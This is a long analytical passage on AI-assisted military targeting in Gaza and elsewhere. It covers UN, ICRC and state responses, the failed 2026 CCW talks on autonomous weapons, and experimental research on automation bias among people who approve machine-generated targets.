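The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. In its reply to the *Guardian*, which had received the officers' testimony from +972, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful, and also require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. In a separate statement to +972, the IDF called its systems "auxiliary tools" for officers.

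The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the lecture that Human Rights Watch examined. In it, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 described software "for finding new terrorists" that the army first used in Gaza in 2021. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

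The military's claim about verification is harder for outsiders to judge. The IDF cited its directives, while the officers described what they did under pressure, which may not have matched those directives. If B.'s account is accurate, listening for a male voice was not the independent examination that the IDF says it requires. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully test the reports without access to the Israeli systems, but says the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army has a tool with the functions of "Where's Daddy?" but could not establish when and where the army used any of the systems or what other intelligence it combined with them.

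Some of the reported figures are better supported than others. Four officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. This was the peak number of potential targets, and the army did not necessarily attack all of them. The 20-second figure comes from B., who was describing in the original investigation how he handled junior militants. A later +972 Magazine article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers". In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast recorded about two years into the war, Abraham said that for many months, checking the target's sex remained the only form of supervision apart from the estimate of civilian deaths. He also said that he needs at least three sources for a claim based on testimony alone, and that *The New York Times* had confirmed the allowance of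 20 civilian deaths.

The error rate of about 10 per cent is the least certain of these figures. Abraham wrote that the staff checked whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, but also that 10 per cent of the targets did not belong to its military wing. These are different criteria, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. If the staff counted a Hamas civil servant as a correct result, the share of people whom the army had no right to attack was higher than 10 per cent. The error rate also applies only to the cut-off in use when the sample was taken.

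Officers who talk to a critical journalist may not be typical. Some of Abraham's sources were appalled by what they had seen, but he said others saw nothing wrong with it and were happy to explain their work. The account is therefore less likely to come entirely from people who wanted to discredit the army.

### The special rapporteurs on homes and civilian deaths

Five special rapporteurs responded in a joint statement that the UN published in April 2024. Their mandates covered housing, food, displaced people, violence against women, and the Palestinian territory. None held the mandate on executions, which Heyns held when he raised the objection to autonomous weapons.

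The rapporteurs wrote that, if the reports about Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" proved true, the systems and "lowered human due diligence" helped to explain how many people had died and how many homes the army had destroyed. They were especially concerned about the use of unguided bombs against family homes at night. They also condemned the bombing of "power targets", which they said were apparently not legitimate military targets.

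These objections concern whom and what the army hit. The rapporteurs did not mention dignity or object to an algorithm rating people. Most of their complaints would still hold if Lavender had identified every fighter correctly, because bombing a fighter at home at night with an unguided weapon endangers his family whether an analyst or a program found him. "Where's Daddy?" increases that danger because it sends its alert when the family may well be there too. An army's duty to minimise civilian harm can require it to attack at another time or place.

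The rapporteurs came closest to discussing human review when they referred to due diligence. They linked the failure to exercise it to civilian casualties and damage to infrastructure, but did not specify what an approver should have checked. They called for reparations from Israel and from the states that had supported the war, but did not ask Israel to slow its approvals or stop using the software.

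One of the UN experts' figures is misleading. They wrote that more than 15,000 deaths, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", had occurred in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to rely largely on AI to select targets. But the same statement put the total killed at over 33,000, so 15,000 is almost half of all deaths, including those of fighters. Abraham, citing Gaza's health ministry, also gave the figure as a share of all deaths. The six weeks include the two weeks before the army reportedly gave general approval for using Lavender's lists. The figure shows how deadly the period was but doesn't measure how many people died because of the software.

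Another special rapporteur, Ben Saul, who covers human rights and counter-terrorism, focused on proportionality. According to The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza* (2024), he commented on the legal implications of the reported allowance of 15 or 20 deaths for each junior militant. People set that allowance, and an army could correct it without changing its software.

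### Guterres on algorithms and human agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further than the rapporteurs in *Secretary-General's Press Encounter on Gaza*, days after the Lavender report. He said he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel was using AI to identify targets in crowded residential areas, with many civilian casualties. He said that no part of a life-and-death decision that affects whole families should be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms". He added that he had warned for years against reducing "the essential role of human agency", and that AI should not help blur accountability.

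Guterres's remark resembles the objection that nobody deliberates about each individual death, although he did not use the word "dignity". His concern is who or what makes the decision, so more accurate targeting would not address it.

Guterres's words "no part" can support a very strict rule. Deciding which names an officer sees is arguably part of the decision to kill, since people the software doesn't flag are less likely to come up for approval. On that reading, he ruled out using Lavender's ratings even if an analyst then spent a week on each one, which is a much stricter position than the ICRC's.

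Guterres's choice of "delegated" suggests a more moderate reading. Someone who asks an adviser for a recommendation, examines it and sometimes rejects it has not delegated the decision. On this reading, an officer delegates the decision by treating a rating as an order, but not by treating it as a reason to investigate. Abraham's sources said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's results as an order. Guterres's remark covers their reported practice on either reading, but it leaves open how much an officer must do to keep the decision. He was speaking at a press conference and did not propose a rule.

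His concern for families also points to a problem that people debating autonomous weapons tend to miss because they focus on the fighter. Lavender at least made an individual assessment, however bad, of each man it marked. If B.'s account is accurate, the man's wife and children affected the decision only as a number that officers compared with an allowance, and for part of the war officers did not really count them.

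Human Rights Watch applied the objection about data to the Israeli systems. It called the process "digital dehumanization" and argued that an army may find it easier to decide whom to harm once it has reduced people to data points and sorted them. Unlike the ICRC, it raised this objection to software whose results humans approve. Part of its argument is a prediction about behaviour that researchers could test. B.'s remark that the machine made killing easier fits the prediction, though it describes only one man's experience.

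Human Rights Watch combined this with more conventional legal arguments. It wrote that Lavender creates a presumption that people are military targets, although the law of war presumes that they are civilians. It also warned that the software could reproduce existing discrimination against Palestinians, and said that Israel had collected much of the data in violation of their right to privacy.

### The Special Committee on distinction

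The UN General Assembly set up the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices in 1968. Its members are three states (Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka), so it lacks the formal independence of the special rapporteurs. Israel has never given it access to the occupied territories. The *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024) therefore relies on what it calls credible media reports for its passage on AI.

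The Committee said the army had reportedly lowered its criteria for selecting targets, accepted more civilian deaths for each fighter, and used AI to generate tens of thousands of targets and track them to their homes. It reported that soldiers had approved strikes "in a matter of seconds". In its view, Israel had systematically disregarded its duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to adopt adequate safeguards against civilian deaths by taking this approach.

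This text links fast approval to a breach of the law of war more clearly than the other UN texts on Gaza. The Committee treated speed as one of several causes, along with home tracking, night strikes and explosive weapons that affect a wide area. It did not claim that approval within seconds is unlawful in itself, which is consistent with Article 57, since that article sets no minimum time. An army could therefore answer part of the criticism by using smaller bombs or attacking in the daytime, while approving its targets just as quickly.

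The Committee did not mention dignity in its passage on AI. The word appears in the next paragraph, which reports a special rapporteur's criticism that Israel had repeatedly driven people from their homes with no regard for their rights to "life, dignity, liberty and security".

The Committee was firmer when it presented its findings in November 2024. In its September report, it had attributed its claim about the speed of approvals to media reports. In its press release, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, it said that AI-assisted targeting "with minimal human oversight", combined with heavy bombs, underscored Israel's disregard of the duty of distinction. The Committee's chair, Peter Mohan Maithri Pieris, also told delegates that Israel had deployed such systems with minimal human oversight, according to a UN meeting summary. This criticism implies that more oversight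 was necessary, but in these passages the Committee did not say who should have exercised it or what they should have examined.

A different UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry, investigates violations in Israel and the Palestinian territory. Its *Legal analysis of the conduct of Israel in Gaza* (2025) applies the Genocide Convention, under which genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. Careless approval of targets could be evidence of this intent but does not establish it by itself, because an officer can approve targets recklessly without intending to destroy the group.

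### Albanese on the companies behind the systems

Francesca Albanese, the special rapporteur on the Palestinian territory, was one of the five experts who signed the April 2024 statement. Her report of 30 June 2025 addresses the role of business. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *From occupation economy to genocide economy* describes the report as denouncing the complicity of companies and universities.

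In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, Albanese criticised companies that supply cloud computing (storage and processing on remote servers). She wrote that servers in Israel provide "a shield from accountability", under contracts with few restrictions and little oversight. She noted that an Israeli colonel had described cloud technology as a weapon. Computer Weekly adds that Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" rely on such platforms.

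This passage concerns the suppliers' accountability. When Heyns and the ICRC wrote about responsibility, they asked whether a person could answer for a particular death. Albanese's criticism applies even if an officer can answer for each death, because a company may have helped make tens of thousands of targeting decisions possible. Her criticism also suggests a remedy that does not depend on the army. According to +972 Magazine, its investigations led one of the world's largest technology companies to block the Israeli military's access to its products.

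A supplier that withdraws storage or computing power can reduce how many people an army is able to rate. It would struggle to improve the approvals, because it does not normally see which files officers open or how long they spend on them. The supplier could ask for this information before signing a contract, in line with the Advisory Committee's call for companies to carry out human rights due diligence, but an army would probably refuse to share it.

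### Approval speeds beyond Gaza

The United States has also sped up its approval of targets. Project Maven now recommends targets as well as analysing drone video. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a Bloomberg report that an operator using Maven can sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, compared with 30 without it. That leaves an average of 45 seconds for each target, down from two minutes.

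These figures are not directly comparable with B.'s 20 seconds. The Maven figure is the most targets an operator can handle in an hour, and it does not show how much other staff had checked beforehand. A target may also be a vehicle or a building, and recognising a tank in an image takes less investigation than establishing that a man belongs to an armed group. Even so, an operator handling 30 targets an hour without the software also had little time for each one, which suggests that AI is not the only cause of haste.

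Most of what UN experts said about Gaza would matter to a military using such a system in another war only if the facts were similar. The rapporteurs' objections to bombing family homes would not apply to an army that used Maven to find artillery in open country. The Special Committee's argument would apply if quick approvals led the army to attack civilians or neglect safeguards. Guterres's remark applies more widely because it concerns delegating the decision, but he spoke of decisions that affect entire families. It is harder to apply to an attack on a gun crew far from any houses, where only soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill are at risk. The dignity objection would protect those soldiers too, but in these statements on Gaza neither the five rapporteurs nor the Special Committee made that claim for fighters whom software had correctly identified.

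## Whether governments have adopted the demand for human judgment

Many governments agree that people should control the use of force, but they have not agreed on a binding rule for how to do so. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but as of November 2026 those talks had failed to produce a mandate for treaty negotiations. They discuss other military AI in the UN General Assembly, including decision-support systems that nominate targets for officers to approve, even if the officers take only seconds. The General Assembly talks have so far led only to reports and informal meetings.

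### The joint call for a treaty by 2026

In October 2023, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly called for new rules on autonomous weapons. They described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They also wanted limits on where, when and for how long armies use autonomous weapons, on the types of targets and on the scale of force. They said a human should be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene and switch it off in time. They wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026, as Spoljaric recalled in a later ICRC statement.

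They also wrote that "Human control must be retained in life and death decisions." Taken alone, that sentence applies to a strike that software proposes and an officer approves, but the treaty they wanted would not cover such a strike. It would give the supervisor of an autonomous weapon specific powers to intervene, while an officer approving targets proposed by software would still have only the general duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

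They warned that weapons which seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians may make governments more willing to fight. A targeting program with a reputation for accuracy could have the same effect, regardless of who approves its results.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the call in August 2026, warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that month that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Software that helps officers choose targets was already in use, so it is too late to ban it before armies adopt it. This difference partly explains why the appeal concentrated on autonomous weapons, since it is easier to ban a weapon before armies depend on it. In 1995, for example, the CCW's members banned blinding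 lasers before any army had used them widely.

### The expert group's draft

The CCW is a framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, and its chair has been revising a draft known as the "rolling text".

In the 2025 version, the chair described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without a human intervening in those tasks. Like the ICRC's definition, this leaves out any system that needs an officer's approval for each target. Negotiators could change that by defining "intervention" to require, for example, that the operator have enough information and time to refuse. A system whose operator can only confirm its choices would then count as an autonomous weapon.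 Heyns took a similar view of weapons whose supervisors cannot realistically override them.

Ethics has had a recognised but modest place in these talks. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed guiding principles for the group. They agreed that ethical perspectives, as well as international law, should guide its work, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles do not mention dignity. Even a perfunctory approval literally satisfies the principle of human responsibility, since the officer who gave it can be held to account.

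In June 2026, the ICRC appealed for a new protocol and asked states to "further strengthen" the rolling text (ICRC, 2026). According to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the expert group adopted a heavily watered-down report in September. Even so, Travers (2026) wrote in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the November discussions could form the basis of a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, and asked what this would mean for "algorithmic warfare".

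### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. Early in the week, a clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, dates from the middle of the conference.

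By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Some delegations wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs in the expert group's existing mandate. Under that wording, states would largely have agreed to continue their existing work.

Delegates also argued about what a new instrument would contain. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons rests partly on ethical grounds, including the dignity objection, so an instrument that only restated existing law would probably leave the ban out.

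On Friday and into the night, supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions. The text went from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, and then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the text contained neither. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

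Løvold draws partly on closed meetings and on what delegates said in the corridors. He blames both Russia and the United States for the outcome, but the specific objections he reports from the last night are all Russian, so the evidence for the American role is thinner, at least for those final hours. There is less doubt about the result, because Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

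Even the strongest proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have required officers to spend longer on targets nominated by software. The failure to agree on a treaty still indirectly hinders people who want such a requirement. To write the treaty, governments would have had to decide what counts as adequate human control, and lawyers could then have applied that answer by analogy to software that supports human decisions.

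Campaigners sometimes treat autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting as one subject. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". Her worry about where the technology is going is reasonable, but a government whose officers approve each strike could reply that the talks do not cover its software.

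Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty this way. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined those treaties. A new treaty negotiated the same way could contain stricter language on human judgment, but it might not bind the armies that use the most AI.

### Resolution 79/239 and the Secretary-General's report

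In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems", which include decision support. The resolution also invited views from other organisations, and the ICRC responded with its sixteen recommendations.

Guterres published the results in June 2025 as UN document A/80/78. It reproduces replies from the European Union and 31 states, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The summary usually attributes a view to "several States" without naming them, so it shows the range of opinion more clearly than how many governments hold each view.

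Governments regarded speed in analysing information and making decisions as one of AI's chief advantages. They also worried that AI would leave less time to decide by accelerating the cycle of observing a situation, interpreting it, deciding and acting. One system can have both effects. A program that finds a target in seconds gives an officer an early warning, but the officer loses that benefit if superiors expect an equally fast approval.

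Some states argued that AI could help armies obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. They said it could give commanders a better understanding of the civilian surroundings, make attacks more accurate and reduce human error. In their view, it might also help investigate civilian deaths and hold those responsible to account.

The best argument for fast analysis is that it can protect civilians. Suppose a family moves into a house next to a weapons store the night before a strike. An analyst with hundreds of hours of drone video to review may miss them, but a program could flag their arrival at once and give the commander a reason to postpone the strike. Fast analysis can also protect civilians when a rocket crew is about to fire on a town.

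But the argument supports fast analysis more than fast approval. An army can use the time that software saves to examine each target more carefully or to approve more targets. Operators using the US system Maven could reportedly approve far more targets in an hour, which left less time for each. Whether civilians benefit also depends on what the software is designed to detect. A program built to detect fighters may miss a family unless its designers also built it to detect civilians.

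States stressed that AI tools should not replace human decision-making. The ICRC goes further and demands that software not impair it either.

The report lists automation bias among the technological risks and attributes it to insufficient operator training. It lists excessive trust in AI and lack of time separately. An army that accepted this explanation might train its officers but leave their workload unchanged.

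In the passage closest to the dignity objection, which is about ethics, several states said that AI could diminish the scope for "compassion, moral reasoning and human judgment". The Human Rights Committee had expressed a similar concern about autonomous weapons, but these states were discussing military AI in general. The report's chapter on opportunities and challenges does not use the word "dignity", and the states' concern is not tied to any particular safeguard.

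The proposals for regulation were equally open-ended. States wanted regulation to be flexible, realistic, incremental and precautionary, and to cover a system from design to decommissioning. These aims can conflict. A government taking a precautionary approach might refuse to use a targeting program until tests showed that officers caught its errors, while one taking an incremental approach might put it into service and adjust the procedures later.

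The General Assembly adopted another resolution in 2025, which led to the informal exchange of June 2026. Governments can use such meetings to compare practices and learn where they disagree, but they do not negotiate a treaty there. The Security Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026, according to UN News.

### Existing law, good practice or new rules

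Russia has long argued that existing IHL is enough to deal with autonomous weapons. India also relied on IHL when it objected to the Human Rights Council's study. The argument from existing law is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because an officer who approves a target is plainly one of the people Article 57 addresses. But the article does not settle whether an army may create the time pressure itself by nominating more targets than its staff can examine.

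US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that no single level suits every weapon and situation. They add that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without manually controlling each shot.

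The American formula covers some systems that the CCW draft leaves out. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that suggest possible targets to an operator, who then selects among them. It is less clear whether it covers planning software separate from any weapon, such as a program that scores a city's residents.

The flexibility is defensible, because a fixed minimum time for approving a target would be too long for a tank in open country and might be too short for a man at home. But outsiders cannot use the formula to show that a particular approval was inadequate. The armed forces decide what is appropriate, and they also benefit from fast approvals.

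The United States and other governments have tried to fill in the details through voluntary good practice. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) expressly counts decision support as a military AI capability. States that endorse it undertake to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The Netherlands and South Korea have promoted similar principles at international summits on responsible military AI.

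Governments that reject a treaty may still accept voluntary texts, and military staff can revise these texts as the technology changes. But an army can set them aside when it most wants speed. The officers who spoke about Lavender described such a change early in the Gaza war, when the army stopped requiring them to look at the underlying intelligence.

Supporters of binding rules have focused on autonomous weapons. Pakistan told the Review Conference that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The ICRC (2025) used broader language in a paper for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, asking states to develop "new legally binding and other instruments" for the risks of new military technologies. Those technologies could include decision support, but the ICRC's specific treaty proposals do not cover it.

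On decision support, the ICRC is closer to governments that rely on existing law and good practice than to campaigners for a new treaty, but it reads that law as more demanding than many of those governments do. For example, it holds that an officer must assess all reasonably available sources before relying on a program's output. A government could accept this reading without signing a new treaty, but it would then have to explain how its officers can assess those sources in a few seconds.

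### The Security Council debate

On 12 November 2026, four days before the Review Conference, the ICRC published a statement headed with Spoljaric's demand that states ensure the future of warfare is "not handed over to machines". On 24 November, after the conference had failed to agree on negotiations, she appealed to the Security Council against putting hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

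"Handed over" suggests a complete transfer of the decision, which an army can deny as long as an officer approves each strike. "Beyond the limits of human control" describes the problem with rapid approval better, because an officer can have formal authority over more targets than he can examine. Neither headline sets a test for AI decision support. Spoljaric was more specific in the ICRC statement recalling the 2026 deadline, where she said that human judgment must remain central when AI supports military decisions, especially those that put people's "lives and dignity" at risk. She demanded a treaty only on autonomous weapons, not on AI decision support.

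At the same Security Council debate, Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", UN News reported. The debate was about technology and conflict in general, but he again singled out autonomous weapons. He also told members that they had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called on states to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. He wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing technology and to develop rules with broad support. He also opposed using technological superiority to violate other countries' sovereignty, and warned against technical barriers and an overly broad idea of national security. Human control was one of several demands, and some of the others were about China's access to technology and its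 rivalry with other powers.

Fu also noted that technology had greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it, and said that governments should show more restraint as a situation becomes more urgent. The ICRC makes a similar case for tactical patience in attacks. But Fu wanted to leave time for diplomacy between states, and he did not apply the advice to an officer approving a list of targets.

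## Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations

The ICRC, the UN bodies and many governments count on a human approver to catch a machine's mistakes. Experiments on how well people do this have had mixed results. In some, people gave up correct judgments because a machine disagreed, while in others they trusted software less than a human adviser. The results seem to depend largely on how sure people are of their own judgment and whether they can check the advice against anything else.

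### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to play drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. They had unlimited time to decide but could not see the symbols again.

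The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random, and nobody told them during the task whether they had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample got 72.1 per cent of their first answers right. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. In the second, 423 online participants reversed their answer in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference, since people still reversed their answer 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine disagreed with them through a text box.

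Participants who deferred to the robot had initially been less confident than those who did not. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for the others. Participants in the second experiment also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Following it would have been sensible if they were right. Their mistake was to believe in an ability they could not check. An officer who sees a score but not the system's error rate is in a similar position. The experiments included no human adviser, so they do not show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague.

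### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to compare machine with human advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aeroplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing.

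People changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

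These figures combine changes after good advice with changes after bad advice, so they measure reliance, not harm. Many participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since the average participant got only slightly more than half of the practice rounds right.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could have worked out the right answer from the picture. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer in an estimated 18.2 per cent of rounds and cadets in 8.3 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

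Both rates are far below those in the drone experiments, partly because the researchers counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues appear to have counted every round with wrong advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake. Even so, the cadets' results suggest that future officers may resist bad advice better than other young people.

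### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The study closest to real targeting found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

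Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it. The finding is strong evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendations. But an officer can trust software less than a colleague and still approve most recommendations from both. Researchers would have to count the bad nominations officers approve to learn how well they protect people from the software's errors.

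Advice can also affect how people weigh lives, which is partly a question of values. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and about 48 per cent of the cadets changed their answer. Robot and human advisers had almost the same effect.

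The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. The experiment had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, the result matters for proportionality, because a system that presents only the case for a strike may influence an officer who would have hesitated after hearing the case against it.

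People seem to ignore the machine in some situations. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra put people in simulated battlefields and had them decide whether to shoot, with or without AI that analysed what they saw. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that the AI made no significant difference in simple situations, where people trusted their own eyes. That fits the drone experiments, in which confident participants kept to their own judgement when the machine disagreed. An officer who approves a name from a list has not seen the target himself and may have little confidence in his own judgement if it conflicts with the machine's score.

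### What time pressure changes

Experiments only partly support the ICRC's warning about automation bias under pressure. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched three to four percentage points more often in harder rounds, but they defined difficulty by how much of the aircraft was hidden as well as by the time limit.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) isolated the effect of time. The researchers recruited 129 people in the United States online and asked them whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They had no time limit for answering but could not see the photographs again. The system was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and the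 researchers told participants so.

With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. People changed their verdict in 17.7 per cent of trials after looking for two seconds and in 14.8 per cent after looking for ten. Part of this small difference arose because people who looked at the faces for less time made more mistakes that the system could correct.

When the system was wrong, people were less accurate than in their first answers, by about 44 per cent with two seconds of viewing, 45 per cent with five and 31 per cent with ten. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version, with a different set of faces that people found easier, produced no significant results.

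Other research is divided on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites one study in which it did and another in which people relied on automation less. Studies of face matching show more consistently that time pressure makes people's own judgment worse, which leaves them less able to notice a machine's mistakes.

Long shifts, as well as short decision times, may affect an officer's judgment. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms but relied on the automatic cues no more or less than before. A tired officer may thus approve a wrong target because he is overconfident in his own judgment, even if he does not overtrust the software.

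### Rejecting sound advice

People also make mistakes by overruling a machine when it is right. In the face-matching experiment, participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict from the system. Their final accuracy was about 13 percentage points below the system's own, so they must have rejected many correct verdicts.

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion rates of about 45 per cent among the public and 44 per cent among cadets, much higher than the rates of automation bias. These figures are probably too high, because the number of rounds used to calculate them suggests that the researchers included every easy round with AI advice. If so, someone who answered correctly, then saw the AI give the same answer and kept it, would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

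Both errors have killed people in real operations. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite error with Patriot air defence missiles in 2003. Established practice was to default to the automated settings, and errors in the automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

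In targeting, the harm from rejecting sound advice depends on what the advice was. An officer who wrongly rejects a recommendation to strike a fighter spares him, at least for the moment, which may endanger the officer's own side. An officer who wrongly rejects a warning that a family has moved into a targeted building may kill them. An army that teaches its officers to distrust all software could therefore undermine the systems that the ICRC wants developers to build to protect civilians.

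### What reduces overreliance

The ICRC recommends training, and the best sign that it helps is the gap of about ten percentage points between West Point cadets and other young people. But the cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. In their comparison, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI, because people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most.

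**Stating how reliable a system is** has a small effect on the public and a larger one on cadets. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as well tested raised the likelihood that people followed its advice by less than two percentage points. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, human or AI, as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning also makes people less likely to pick up an AI's biases. But an officer cannot tell from an average error rate which nomination is wrong. Participants in the face-matching experiment knew the system's exact accuracy and still accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct verdicts.

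Another possible remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's output. Participants did this in the drone, aircraft and face-matching experiments, and many still changed correct answers to wrong ones. A quick first judgment is therefore not enough. It may help somewhat, but these experiments can't show whether it does, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberate thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance, though the task was planning healthy meals. For a target list, an army could hide a man's score until an analyst had examined the other intelligence and recorded an opinion. This would take longer, and the analyst would still know that the software had picked him out.

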